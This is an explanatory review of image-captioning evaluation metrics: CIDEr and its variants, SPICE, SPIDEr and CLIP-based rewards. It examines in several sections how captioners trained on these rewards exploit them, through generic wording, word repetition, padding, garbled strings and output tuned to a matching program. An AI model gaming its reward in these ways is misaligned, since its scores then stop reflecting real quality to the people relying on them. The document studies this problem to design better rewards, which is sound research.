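This is a good reply to anyone who treats CIDEr as a measure of overall quality, but it has two weaknesses. First, Vedantam and colleagues asked their writers for more than typical descriptions. Their instructions also said that a good description should help someone pick out the image from a collection of similar ones. A caption that fits every photograph of a plane is typical, but it doesn't help anyone pick out a particular one.

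Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On Distinctive Image Captioning via Comparing and Reweighting*, give an example of a caption that does little to distinguish its image from similar ones. A captioner trained with cross-entropy and then CIDEr wrote "A living room with a couch and a table" for two quite different living rooms. Compared with human captions of images similar to the first room, this caption averaged 141.5 on CIDEr, while four human captions of the same room averaged only 40 to 73. The captioner's wording is typical of living rooms in general and says little about this one.

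The second weakness is that a machine's caption can be closer to the consensus than human captions are. In Honda and colleagues' tests, human captions scored 88.4 and the CIDEr-trained Transformer scored 127.7. A machine probably wouldn't beat people by 39 points if the score measured only how closely a caption resembled what a person would write.

A short calculation, again not from a published paper, explains how this happens. Treat each caption as a list of weights scaled to a length of 1, and suppose two people's captions of the same image have an average cosine similarity of s. The average of very many such lists then has a length of √s, and its expected similarity to the next person's caption is also √s, which is larger than s whenever s is below 1. A human score of 88.4 corresponds to an s of about 0.088, whose square root is 0.297, or 297 on the usual scale. A captioner can't reach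 297, because no real sentence can contain a little of everyone's wording. But 297 is so far above the human score that captions can fall well short of it and still beat people's, if they are nearer the average than any one person's caption is.

A high score can be a poor guide to caption quality, as the captioner that borrows its captions shows. On the COCO server, captions that people had written for other photographs scored 0.886 on CIDEr-D, while captions written for the right photographs scored 0.854. In a comparison by Devlin and colleagues, people judged only 26.5% of the borrowed captions to be as good as human ones or better, compared with 34.0% for a system that wrote new captions.

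Honda and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether predictable wording makes captions better. They briefly retrained the last layer of the Transformer on human captions, giving extra weight to words it had given low probability. It then used 1,776 different words instead of 753, and its CIDEr score fell from 127.7 to 103.1. Five people rated captions for each of 50 images. Out of 5, average correctness rose from 4.42 to 4.45 and fluency from 4.83 to 4.84. The raters found the new captions more specific, scoring them 3.34 on a scale where 3 meant as specific as the old ones.

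A loss of almost 25 CIDEr points therefore came with no measurable loss of correctness or fluency. The test used only 50 images, so it could have missed a small decline, but the raters should have noticed if those 25 points had reflected a large difference in accuracy.

### Generic captions before CIDEr training

Another defence is that captions were generic before anyone trained on CIDEr. In *Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015), Devlin, Cheng and colleagues compared several early captioners on 20,244 COCO images. The table shows how many captions were distinct, how many also appeared in the training data, and how many were at least as good as a human caption according to human judges. The recurrent network had only ordinary training on human captions. The word-detection system first predicts which words should appear and then arranges them into a sentence.

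| Source of captions | Different captions | Also in training data | At least as good as human | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.4% | 4.8% | – | – |
| Word-detection system | 47.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 25.7 |
| Recurrent network | 33.1% | 60.3% | 29.0% | 25.7 |
| Borrowed captions | 36.6% | 100% | 27.6% | 26.0 |

The recurrent network repeated itself heavily and took most of its captions word for word from the training data, although it wasn't trained with a CIDEr reward. The borrowed captions scored slightly higher on BLEU than the network did. Devlin and colleagues note that generic captions such as "a close up of a plate of food" fit many images, and suggest that COCO may lack variety.

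The same results suggest that generic wording does some harm. The recurrent network and the word-detection system had equal BLEU scores, but people preferred the word-detection system's captions, which were copied and repeated less often. Devlin and colleagues think this novelty partly explains the preference. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Chan and colleagues also blame the data. Their most convincing evidence that captions are formulaic is that a captioner needs only 824 words to produce 90% of what people write about COCO images. They also estimate that a writer of a ten-word COCO caption makes only about 3.5 real choices, because the preceding words already determine the rest. This is weaker evidence, since the same estimate for Wikipedia text is 3.7.

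The ideal result of cross-entropy training is a captioner that produces each caption as often as people do, including the unusual ones. Generic captions come largely from choosing the most probable words after training, which explains why Luo and Shakhnarovich could get four times as many different words from one captioner by changing the temperature. When a captioner is trained on a reward instead, the expected reward is highest if it always writes the one caption with the highest expected score, so training on almost any reward, not just CIDEr, would cause some loss of variety for a single image.

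### How much of the loss comes from the metric?

People almost never repeat a caption, so human captions for 5,000 images would include close to 5,000 different ones. The plain captioner fell 2,300 short of 5,000 after cross-entropy training and 2,758 short after CIDEr training, so roughly 17% of its final shortfall appeared during CIDEr training. For the five captioners in the earlier table, this share ranges from about 1% to 17%.

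The same calculation gives 12% for the test in which people chose between two images and 28% for words that the references didn't contain. So most of the gap between human and machine captions existed before training on CIDEr began. The loss of vocabulary is harder to divide up because Honda and colleagues don't report how many different words people used for the same images.

Even the smaller part may not all be due to CIDEr, since these captioners switched to reinforcement learning and the new reward at the same time. Honda and colleagues blame the learning method. A captioner trained with cross-entropy already gives too much probability to frequent words, so its sampled captions consist mostly of those words. Reinforcement learning can only reward words that the captioner samples, so the frequent ones become even more probable. They show that captions sampled after reinforcement learning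 contain a larger share of the most frequent words than those sampled after cross-entropy training.

But reinforcement learning doesn't always increase repetition. Luo and colleagues used the same learning method with a reward that combined CIDEr with a measure of how well a program could match the caption to its image. When the matching measure had a strong weight, the plain captioner wrote 4,634 different captions, compared with 2,242 for CIDEr alone and 2,700 for cross-entropy. The choice of reward therefore strongly affects how often a captioner repeats itself. Whether it affects vocabulary as much is less clear, because the study counted captions, not words. Running self-critical training with and without CIDEr's rarity weights, then counting the different words in the captions, would help separate the two explanations.

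The metric can also reduce variety without being used in training, because researchers use it to choose how a captioner picks its words. Luo and Shakhnarovich compared five methods of picking words on a captioner trained only with cross-entropy. Beam search had the highest average CIDEr score (1.073) and the lowest diversity on Wang and Chan's measure (0.588), so a researcher choosing by CIDEr would have picked the least varied captions. The other four methods scored 0.919 to 0.941 on CIDEr and 0.717 to 0.754 on diversity.

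## What happens when reference captions are long or few?

CIDEr-D's length factor suits COCO, where each image has about five references of about ten words. When references are much longer, a sensible caption can easily differ from them in length by 20 words, and the factor removes almost its whole score. When an image has only one reference, a caption gets no credit for wording that a second writer might have used.

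The main test of captioning with long references, and only one per image, comes from a Portuguese dataset collected from Instagram and described in *#PraCegoVer* (Oliveira dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021). Its references are descriptions that people add to their images for readers who can't see them, using the hashtag #PraCegoVer (roughly, "for the blind to see"). In the subset of about 63,000 images used for experiments, each image has one reference. The references average 37.8 words, with a standard deviation of 26.8.

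The team trained the captioner AoANet to optimize CIDEr-D with the self-critical method. It scored 120.8 on COCO and 3.2 on the Portuguese data. The team had expected a drop because the Portuguese descriptions are longer and vary more in length.

Later that year the same team proposed CIDEr-R, a version of the metric for such data. In that paper, dos Santos and colleagues trained AoANet three times on each of several datasets. The table shows the model's average CIDEr-D scores after training to optimize CIDEr-D.

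| Dataset | References per image | Average words | Standard deviation | Training images | CIDEr-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 5 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 113,287 | 120.5 |
| COCO subset | 5 | 10.6 | 2.8 | 71,428 | 115.3 |
| COCO subset, longest reference only | 1 | 13.7 | 3.9 | 71,428 | 97.9 |
| #PraCegoVer, up to 10 words | 1 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 8,531 | 8.8 |
| #PraCegoVer, up to 20 words | 1 | 13.8 | 4.3 | 33,892 | 9.5 |
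| #PraCegoVer, all lengths | 1 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 37,881 | 4.7 |

Length and the number of references can't explain most of the gap. The COCO subset with one reference and the Portuguese subset of up to 20 words are nearly identical in both respects, yet the scores are 97.9 and 9.5. The Portuguese subset has half as many training images and more than four times as many different words (18,829 against 4,365). A captioner usually can't work out a stranger's name from a photograph, and *A Comparative Evaluation of Transformer-Based Vision Encoder-Decoder Models* (Bromonschenkel, Oliveira and Paixão, 2024) reports that names of people and places, and multi-sentence descriptions, significantly lowered other captioners' performance on the same Portuguese dataset.

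### Repeating words to reach the reference length

The captioner trained on CIDEr-D scored low and also repeated words. For an aerial photograph of a toll plaza, it wrote a caption that begins, in translation, "aerial aerial aerial photo of the city of Florianópolis showing houses houses". The full caption has 20 words, and six of them are "houses".

Dos Santos and colleagues blame the length factor. A caption 20 words shorter than its reference keeps 0.4% of its score, so adding the missing words multiplies that factor by about 260.

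CIDEr-D's clipping denies extra credit for repeated words, but its effect is too small to stop a short caption from raising its score by repeating words to match a long reference's length. Suppose a 20-word caption has no repeated words, the reference has 40 words and contains each matching n-gram once, and all n-grams have equal weight. Writing the whole caption twice halves its similarity to the reference but removes the length penalty, so the score rises almost 130-fold. Adding 20 more copies of the last word instead cuts the similarity to about a fifth, and the score still rises more than 50-fold.

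The gain from repetition is smaller for the toll plaza caption, whose reference has 23 words. Without its repetitions, the caption would say roughly that this is an aerial photo of Florianópolis showing houses, with some houses in the background. That takes 12 words in Portuguese, which lowers the length factor from 0.88 to 0.19. If all words have equal weight, the repetitions reduce the single-word similarity by 41%, and neither version matches any sequence of two or more words in the reference. The repetitive caption still scores 2.8 times as high as the shorter one.

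### Did the reward cause the repetition?

These calculations show that padding a caption can raise its score when the reference is much longer, but not that padding raises scores on average, because a captioner has to choose a length without seeing the reference.

If reference lengths followed a bell curve with each dataset's average and standard deviation, a captioner that always wrote captions of average length would have an average length factor of roughly 0.94 on COCO but only 0.22 on #PraCegoVer. On #PraCegoVer, always writing 38 words would give a factor only about 30% higher than always writing 18, since many references are much shorter or longer than 38 words. If the captioner reached 38 words by writing everything twice, the loss of similarity would outweigh that gain. Padding would raise the score only if the captioner could predict from the image which references were long.

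The formula also gives no reason to pad with repeated words rather than new ones. In the 20-word example, adding 20 different words that match nothing leaves 71% of the similarity, while repeating the caption leaves 50%. Clipping makes repetition the worse choice, so the captioner's preference for it probably has another cause.

Some of the team's own examples don't look like padding. For a photograph of a cat with her kittens, the captioner trained on CIDEr-D repeated the word for "cat" in a 12-word caption, while the reference has 60 words. For three women in a bookshop, it wrote 23 words against a reference of 47. In the dataset paper, Oliveira dos Santos and colleagues had given nearly the opposite explanation, that training on CIDEr-D teaches captioners to write short sentences. Neither paper reports the average length of the generated captions or how often they repeated words.

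The English examples fit the padding explanation better. After training on the COCO subset with one reference, the captioner described two kayaks as "a yellow and yellow boat" in a 16-word caption that also ended in "boat". The kayak reference has only nine words, but the training references average almost 14, so the captioner may have been padding towards a typical length.

We still need to know how much the captioner repeated itself before it was rewarded for CIDEr-D. *Training for Diversity in Image Paragraph Captioning* (Melas-Kyriazi, Han and Rush, 2018) makes this comparison possible for English paragraphs, which usually have five to eight sentences. After cross-entropy training alone, the paper's captioner repeated itself heavily. For one photograph of a skateboarder, it wrote seven times that the man was wearing a black shirt and black pants.

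A penalty then lowered the probability of any word that would complete a three-word run already in the paragraph, and it grew with each earlier occurrence of the run. It applied while the captioner was generating text and didn't change the metric.

| Training | Penalty on repeated runs | CIDEr | Repeated three-word runs per paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No | 12.9 | 25.9 |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 22.7 | 0.67 |
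| Self-critical | No | 13.8 | not reported |
| Self-critical | Yes | 30.6 | 3.70 |

Human paragraphs averaged 0.62 repeated runs. The repetition therefore began before CIDEr training, and self-critical training without the penalty barely improved the score. Removing repetition raised CIDEr a great deal, so repeating words was a poor way to score well on these paragraphs.

AoANet may have had the same weakness. Dos Santos and colleagues trained it for only two passes through the data with cross-entropy, then 15 optimizing the metric. Perhaps the captioner already tended to repeat likely words, and the length factor penalized long captions too weakly to prevent this. Measuring repetition before and after the second stage would test this explanation.

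### CIDEr-R's two penalties

CIDEr-R keeps CIDEr-D's clipped, rarity-weighted similarity but replaces the length factor with two terms. As before, c is the number of words in the candidate and r is the number in the reference.

- Length penalty: exp(−(c − r)²/r²)
- Repetition penalty: the product of f(w) over all the different words w in the candidate, raised to the power 1/c

If the reference contains the word, f(w) is 1 ÷ (1 + d), where d is the difference between the word's counts in the candidate and the reference. If the reference doesn't contain it, f(w) is 1 divided by the word's count in the candidate. A new word used once therefore gets no penalty from f(w), while one used six times has an f(w) of 1/6.

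The score for n-grams of length n is:

CIDEr-Rₙ = (10/m) × Σⱼ similarityⱼ × (repetition penalty)ⱼ^0.8 × (length penalty)ⱼ^0.2

The team used a random search to choose the weight of 0.8 on repetition. They report that this weight produces shorter captions than the length penalty alone, as expected when the weight on length is small.

The next table shows the length terms for a 40-word reference.

| Words in the caption | CIDEr-D's length factor | CIDEr-R's length penalty | The same, with its weight of 0.2 |
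|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000004 | 0.570 | 0.894 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.779 | 0.951 |
| 30 | 0.249 | 0.939 | 0.988 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.249 | 0.939 | 0.988 |
| 80 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.368 | 0.819 |

A 30-word caption loses three quarters of its score under CIDEr-D. Under CIDEr-R, the length penalty lowers its score by 6% at full strength and about 1% with the chosen weight. With that weight, the length penalty can't lower the score of a caption that is too short by more than 18%, even if the caption has one word, so nearly all the penalty for short captions has to come from cosine similarity.

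For the toll plaza photograph, CIDEr-R's two penalties together come to 0.84 for the repetitive caption and 0.87 for the version without repetitions. The repetitive caption is also less similar to the reference, so its final score is 43% lower than the shorter caption's. Under CIDEr-D, its score was 2.8 times as high as the shorter caption's. Most of this reversal comes from measuring length relative to the reference. With the length penalty at full strength and no repetition penalty, the repetitive caption would still score 27% lower.

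### How good is the evidence for CIDEr-R?

Dos Santos and colleagues first tested whether CIDEr-R agrees with people's choices between two captions, using PASCAL-50S, the dataset built for the original CIDEr study. Overall, CIDEr-R performed about as well as CIDEr-D. With one reference, it was 1.2 percentage points more accurate at comparing two machine captions. If they used all 1,000 such pairs, the difference is about 12 pairs. They report no significance test.

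The test is also weak evidence about long references, because PASCAL-50S sentences average 8.8 words. At that length, the denominator in CIDEr-R's length penalty is about 77, almost the same as the 72 in CIDEr-D's length factor, so any gain must come mainly from the repetition penalty or the low weight on length.

It does address the shortage of references, which affects all such metrics. In a pilot study by Vedantam and colleagues, a version of ROUGE that compares single words matched human judgments on 63% of pairs with one reference and 77% with five. A gain of 1.2 points makes up little of that 14-point difference.

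The team also trained captioners on each metric and compared them with SPICE, which neither captioner had been trained on.

| Dataset | Trained on CIDEr-D | Trained on CIDEr-R |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 21.1 | 20.3 |
| COCO subset, five references | 20.3 | 19.2 |
| COCO subset, one reference | 22.7 | 23.5 |
| Flickr30k | 12.2 | 11.9 |

Training with CIDEr-R lowered the SPICE score on full COCO and raised it on the subset with one reference per image. The difference on Flickr30k, another photograph dataset, was within the variation between runs. Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that CIDEr-R is the better reward when images have one reference. But they built the subset by keeping each image's longest reference and dropping images whose longest reference was of medium length. This made the references longer and more varied in length as well as reducing their number, and either the lengths or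 the number could explain the result. On the same subset, CIDEr-R training lowered BLEU-4 from 11.0 to 9.5 and METEOR from 16.7 to 15.6.

SPICE needs a parser that was not available for Portuguese, so the Portuguese results depend on the other metrics. On descriptions of up to 20 words, training on CIDEr-R raised even the CIDEr-D score, from 9.5 to 10.9. This is the strongest result in favor of CIDEr-R, since a captioner normally does best on the metric it was trained on. But on descriptions of all lengths, training on CIDEr-R lowered CIDEr-D from 4.7 to 3.3, METEOR from 7.1 to 5.0 and BLEU-4 from 1.6 to 0.7. Only the CIDEr-R score rose, from 10.8 to 12.6.

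The evidence for CIDEr-R on long references is therefore limited to a few sample captions. The CIDEr-R caption for the toll plaza photograph avoids repetition but mentions Brasília and a blue sky, neither of which is in the reference. No one rated the Portuguese captions for accuracy or fluency.

Finally, the team wrote 15 test cases to expose weaknesses in the metrics. Each has a reference, a caption that describes the image correctly and one that doesn't. SPICE scored the correct caption higher in 11 cases, CIDEr-R and METEOR in four each, CIDEr-D and ROUGE-L in one each, and BLEU-4 in none. The cases use only three images and repeat many captions, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often the metrics fail on ordinary captions.

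One reference caption describes a bird on a cow's back, with a dog and another bird nearby. CIDEr-D gave 201.1 to a garbled caption containing "on the on on on cat" and 12.5 to the correct "A cow and a dog on a street". CIDEr-R gave them 129.6 and 133.2, ranking the correct caption slightly higher, but it still scored the garbled caption above three of the other four correct captions.

Other failures are unrelated to length or repetition. When the researchers changed the girl to a dog in a caption about a birthday candle, CIDEr-R and CIDEr-D both scored the false caption 537.4, higher than all five correct paraphrases. The new penalties don't affect a caption of the right length with one wrong word.

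### Use since 2021

Few researchers have adopted CIDEr-R for ordinary image captioning. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2025) reviewed 314 papers in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* and found 71 automatic metrics, including CIDEr-R. Most papers used only BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE. CIDEr-R was not among the 20 metrics they tested, each of which had to appear in at least two papers a year on average. The survey left out video captioning and papers on languages other than English, so it would have missed some uses for which CIDEr-R seems best suited.

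*ExCap3D* (2025), a paper on describing objects in 3D scans of rooms, does use CIDEr-R. But it labels the metric "CIDEr" in its results, so a reader who looks only at the tables would probably mistake the scores for CIDEr-D.

The choice of CIDEr-R could affect the comparison. On descriptions of object parts, the new system scored 32.3 on CIDEr-R and an earlier system, Vote2Cap-DETR, scored 13.3. The two were close on ROUGE (21.7 and 20.7), and the earlier system led on METEOR (22.7 to 20.8). Some sample captions from the earlier systems repeat a phrase until the researchers cut it off. CIDEr-R's repetition penalty may therefore account for part of the new system's lead, but measuring its effect would require CIDEr-D scores for the same captions.

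*Brazilian Portuguese Image Captioning with Transformers* (2026) still presents #PraCegoVer as the first large captioning dataset in Portuguese. It doesn't settle whether CIDEr-R is a better metric or reward than CIDEr-D. Medical reports and video would be good tests, since their descriptions often run to several sentences, but there seems to be no direct comparison of the two on either.

The video evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond Portuguese. *Fine-grained length controllable video captioning with ordinal embeddings* reports that a target of 20 words sharply lowered CIDEr on a second dataset, Spoken MiT, even though the captioner had enough training data for that length. Longer references don't necessarily restore CIDEr scores. *ReflectCAP* (2026) reports scores of only 3.6 and 3.9 for detailed image captions evaluated against long human references, and treats CIDEr as supplementary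 evidence.

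## Can a different reward produce specific and fluent captions?

Counting the end token stops a captioner from breaking off mid-phrase, and CIDEr-R changes the penalties for length and repetition. Both still reward matching n-grams, and so favour wording that fits many pictures. Other teams have used rewards that check how well a caption fits its own image. These make captions more specific, but they also lead captioners to repeat words unless something else in the reward protects fluency. The versions that worked best all combine two measures.

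In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2017) set out two criteria for a captioning metric. It should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and it should not give high scores to any others. The second criterion matters most in training, because a captioner can find high-scoring captions that no person or earlier captioner would have written.

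### Comparing content with SPICE

SPICE compares the content of captions instead of their wording. As Labbé and colleagues describe it, the calculation has four steps:

1. A parser analyses the grammar of the candidate and of each reference.
2. Rules turn each sentence into a graph of objects, attributes and relations. An attribute belongs to one object, and a relation connects two.
3. The program merges the graphs of all the references into one.
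4. It lists the items in both graphs, ignoring duplicates, and compares the lists.

The score is 2 × matching items ÷ (candidate items + reference items), which combines precision and recall.

Suppose the references are "a red car on a wet street" and "a car on a street near a tree". Their merged list has seven items: three objects (car, street, tree), two attributes (red car, wet street) and two relations (car on street, street near tree). The candidate "a car on a street" has three items, all of which match, so it scores 6/10, or 0.60. "A red car on a street" scores 8/11, or 0.73, even though only one writer mentioned the colour.

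Merging the references weakens the incentive to leave out details. If one writer in ten would mention a car's colour, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five references mentions it. By the formula, an extra item raises the expected score if its chance of matching is more than half the current score. Captioners trained on COCO typically score about 0.2 on SPICE, so the threshold is about 10%, and naming the colour raises the expected score. In the earlier CIDEr example, the same detail lowered it.

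A threshold of 10% also makes unlikely guesses worth adding. SPICE has no length penalty, and because it ignores duplicates, repeating an item doesn't lower the score.

Liu and colleagues trained a captioner on SPICE alone and got long, repetitive captions. For a photograph of a fire truck, the caption began "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and mentioned a bus three more times. All four of this captioner's sample captions are 30 words long, the limit at which the team cut captions off, so it probably hadn't finished any of them.

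### SPIDEr

To fix this, the team used SPIDEr, which weights SPICE and CIDEr equally. The captioner trained on it described the same photograph as "a red fire truck is on a city street".

To test the new reward, the team had people rate captions for 492 COCO test images as bad, okay, good or excellent. Three people rated each caption, and the majority decided. After cross-entropy training alone, 38% of captions were rated better than bad. The captioner trained on SPIDEr had a share 4 percentage points higher than one trained on a weighted mix of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE (p = 0.014), even though the second captioner scored higher on all four of those metrics. In a separate check, raters judged 87% of human captions better than bad, a far higher share than for any of the captioners.

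The ratings show that SPIDEr was a better reward than the mix, but not that SPICE made it better. Raters didn't see captions from a captioner trained on CIDEr alone, the natural comparison. SPICE may have contributed little, because CIDEr-D scores, before the usual multiplication by 100, are around 1, about five times as large as SPICE scores. On the COCO server, the SPIDEr-trained captioner scored 100.0 on CIDEr-D and the CIDEr-trained one scored 99.5.

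Liu and colleagues argue that SPIDEr automatically meets the first criterion because SPICE and CIDEr both do. The claim about CIDEr is hard to accept, since they also point out that human captions scored lower on the standard metrics than those of the winners of the 2015 COCO challenge.

SPIDEr also keeps CIDEr's sensitivity to individual words, as the earlier sheep and goat captions showed. Labbé and colleagues had a captioner generate 100 candidates for each recording in AudioCaps and kept the one with the highest SPIDEr score. The selected captions averaged 0.953, while human captions scored against the other references averaged 0.564. The team had already seen smaller sets of candidates exceed the human score, and concluded that their system writes human-like captions but fails to select them. Another reading is that SPIDEr fails the second criterion, since picking whichever candidate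 happens to share rare words with the references is enough to outscore human captions. Nobody rated the selected captions, so the experiment doesn't show which reading is correct.

SPICE therefore removed the incentive to leave out details that few people mention, but it created an incentive to keep adding items. Combining SPICE with CIDEr controls this but brings back CIDEr's bias toward predictable phrases.

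### Rewarding captions that identify their image

A more direct way to get specific captions is to reward a caption for distinguishing its image from others. Luo and colleagues used a matching program, trained on human captions, that gives each pair of image and caption a similarity s. Their reward is:

CIDEr(c) − λ × L(c, I)

Here c is the caption, I is its image and λ sets the weight of the penalty L:

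L(c, I) = max[0, 0.2 + s(I, c′) − s(I, c)] + max[0, 0.2 + s(I′, c) − s(I, c)]

The first term compares caption c with c′, the caption that best fits image I among those of the other images in the training batch. The second compares image I with I′, the other image in the batch that best fits c. The penalty is zero when the correct pair scores at least 0.2 higher than both mismatched pairs. With 128 images in a batch, a caption such as "a large airplane is flying in the sky" is likely to receive a penalty if another image in the batch shows a plane.

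The next table shows results for the attention captioner on 1,000 test images. The last two columns show how often the program picked the correct image from a pair of similar ones, and how often at least four of five people did.

| Captions | CIDEr | Program correct | At least four of five people correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 122.0 | 68.6% | 59.1% |
| CIDEr only | 126.0 | 68.2% | 56.0% |
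| CIDEr and penalty, λ = 1 | 127.7 | 72.6% | 61.7% |
| CIDEr and penalty, λ = 10 | 114.3 | 79.8% | 64.6% |
| Human | – | 74.3% | 82.4% |

A light penalty improved every reported score. Luo and colleagues were somewhat surprised that even CIDEr rose, and suggest that the extra term helped training escape a poor solution. A heavy penalty made captions easier for people to identify but lowered CIDEr by almost 12 points compared with training on CIDEr alone.

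The penalty also restored some of the details that CIDEr training had removed. On the validation images, SPICE's colour score rose from 7.2 with CIDEr alone to 9.3 with λ = 1 and 12.9 with λ = 10, above its level before CIDEr training.

But the heavy penalty could also produce repetition. For a plane at dusk, the captioner trained with λ = 10 wrote a caption that began "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset". The sunset does distinguish this picture from the similar one people saw beside it, and the matching program doesn't check whether the sentence makes sense. Wang and colleagues also warn that giving image matching too much weight can make a captioner repeat distinctive words.

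The table contains further evidence of gaming. The program identified images more reliably from the λ = 10 captions than from human captions, while people did much better with the human ones, so some of what the captioner learned helped only the program. Luo and colleagues tested for this with a second, separately trained matching program and concluded from its similar results that the captioner had not overfitted to the first. But the second program had the same design and also did better with the λ = 10 captions (79.1%) than with the human ones (74.1%), so the two programs probably share the same weaknesses.

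CIDEr kept the captions readable in this experiment. Luo and colleagues did not use the matching penalty alone because it does not directly penalize poor fluency. When they combined it with cross-entropy training instead of CIDEr, fluency dropped abruptly as λ increased.

### Penalising resemblance to similar images

*Compare and Reweight* (2020) introduced a measure of distinctiveness that needs no matching program to score a caption. Between-set CIDEr, or CIDErBtw, is a caption's average CIDEr score against the human captions of similar images:

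CIDErBtw(c) = average of CIDEr(c, c′) over all captions c′ of the similar images

A lower score means a more distinctive caption. Wang and colleagues normally use five similar images, which have 25 captions between them. They subtract the measure from the reward:

reward = weighted CIDEr(c) − α × CIDErBtw(c)

The first term is CIDEr with more weight on the references that are themselves distinctive, and α is between 0.1 and 0.8.

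A short calculation, not from a published paper, shows what the subtraction does. It ignores clipping, length and the weighting of references, and assumes that all references have equally long weight vectors. Both terms then compare the same caption with different references, so the reward is CIDEr with an adjusted credit for each n-gram. The credit is the share of the image's own references that contain the n-gram, minus α times the share of the similar images' references that contain it.

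Suppose 40% of the references for a picture of a living room mention a couch and 20% mention a bookshelf. If 60% of the captions of similar rooms mention a couch and none mention a bookshelf, an α of 0.5 lowers the credit for "couch" from 40% to 10% and leaves the credit for "bookshelf" at 20%, so "bookshelf" now gets more credit although fewer references mention it.

Wang and colleagues combined this reward with changes to the cross-entropy stage. They gave more weight to rare words and lowered the probability of words from similar images' captions. The table compares ordinary self-critical training with their full method. The last column shows how often a matching program, given a caption, ranked the correct image first among the test images.

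| Captioner | CIDEr | CIDErBtw | Correct image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 104.4 → 104.6 | 90.1 → 89.3 | 11.4% → 13.2% |
| Att2in | 118.0 → 118.5 | 87.4 → 87.1 | 16.0% → 17.3% |
| UpDown | 121.9 → 123.1 | 86.8 → 86.0 | 18.5% → 21.4% |
| Transformer | 125.1 → 128.5 | 86.7 → 84.0 | 23.4% → 25.8% |

The captions became slightly more distinctive without losing any CIDEr. The best caption under the new reward generally isn't the best under CIDEr, so a captioner that had already maximised CIDEr would have scored lower on it. The lack of a drop suggests that ordinary training had not maximised CIDEr, as Luo and colleagues also supposed.

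The improvement in distinctiveness is smaller than the loss caused by training on CIDEr. Self-critical training on CIDEr raised the Transformer's CIDErBtw from 81.0 to 86.7, and the full method lowered it only to 84.0. An earlier version, without the two changes to the cross-entropy stage, reached 82.7 and ranked the correct image first more often (26.5%), though its CIDEr score was slightly lower (127.8).

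A sample caption shows the same partial improvement. Two images of living rooms had earlier received the same caption. For the first, the new Transformer's caption included a "wooden table and a large window", which lowered its CIDErBtw from 141.5 to 76.8, still higher than the score of any of the four human captions.

CIDErBtw can be gamed when used alone, because a caption of random words resembles no other caption and gets the best score, zero. The CIDEr term in the reward normally prevents this. The reward becomes negative only if a caption's CIDEr score is lower than α × CIDErBtw, and then adding irrelevant words raises it towards zero. With an average CIDEr of 125 and CIDErBtw of 87, the reward stays well above zero even at an α of 0.8, so this should affect only poor captions. Subtracting CIDErBtw weakens the incentive for generic wording but doesn't remove it. The subtraction also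 doesn't check for unfinished sentences, so the reward still depends on the end token to discourage them.

### CLIP as a reward

Cho and colleagues (2022) dropped the references from the reward in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*. They used CLIP, a program trained on a huge number of images and texts from the web. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, and the lists for a matching image and text are similar. The reward is 2.5 times the cosine similarity between the image's list and the caption's list, or zero if the similarity is negative.

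This removes all of CIDEr's incentives, because the reward contains no reference length, rarity weights or consensus to match. A correct detail can raise the reward even if no human writer mentioned it.

However, CLIP's training did not require it to model grammar, and the captioner exploited this. Its caption for a view of planes through an airport window mentioned "a terminal window" twice and ended in "motion position area motionn". Its caption for a street full of cyclists ended in "motion stance p".

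To address this, the team taught CLIP to recognise damaged sentences. They made negative examples by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human captions. They trained CLIP's text encoder, with a small added network, to estimate the probability g that a caption is grammatical. The new reward is 2 × CLIP score + g. With this reward, the captioner wrote a readable caption for the cyclists, about people on bikes "on the busy street with a blue sign".

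The next table compares the rewards on COCO. For the third column, CLIP ranked the test images by how well they matched each caption. The last column shows how many of the words in people's descriptions of the background also appeared in the captions, as a share, on a separate set of 1,000 images.

| Reward | CIDEr | CLIP score | Correct image ranked first | Background words included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
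| None (cross-entropy) | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| CLIP | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% | 20.8% |
| CIDEr and CLIP | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% | 13.0% |
| CLIP and grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% | 21.8% |

CLIP picked the correct image from human captions only 29.5% of the time. Cho and colleagues interpret the higher rates for their captioners as a sign that the captions are distinctive. But the garbled captions had the highest rate, and CLIP also supplied the reward, so we can't tell from these rates whether captions contain useful detail or merely suit CLIP.

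The background column is better evidence because people supplied the words. Training on CLIP raised the background score from 11.6% to 20.8%. Adding the grammar term raised it slightly further, but removed about two thirds of the gain in CLIP score. Much of that gain therefore probably came from strings of words that added no information about the background. Results for objects and relations are similar, with little or no loss from the grammar term.

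Adding CIDEr to the CLIP reward produced almost the same captions as CIDEr alone, at least by these measures. CIDEr kept the captions fluent but removed most of the extra detail. The grammar term kept them fluent without this loss, so it is more useful to combine with CLIP.

People compared captions for 50 images from another dataset, Conceptual Captions. They preferred the caption from the captioner trained on CLIP and grammar in 51.0% of comparisons and the one from the CIDEr-trained captioner in 30.8%, with the rest tied. The result was much closer against the captioner trained only with cross-entropy, at 49.0% to 41.8%. Only the first preference looks strong, although Cho and colleagues describe both that way.

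The judges compared the captions overall and on background, objects, attributes and relations. None of these five comparisons was specifically about grammar, so the evidence that the grammar term works comes from sample captions and the rise in CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0.

Grammatical captions can still be wrong. The new caption for the airport photograph mentions planes "parked on a wet airport terminal". A human writer had mentioned a wet tarmac, which the CIDEr-trained captioner left out. The CLIP-trained captioner included the wetness but described the terminal as wet instead of the tarmac, and neither half of the reward prevented this.

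### Fluency checks in audio captioning

Audio captioning took its metrics from image captioning and had the same problem. *Improving Audio Caption Fluency with Automatic Error Correction* (2023) observes that earlier work, some of which used CIDEr as a reward, improved metric scores while ignoring grammatical errors.

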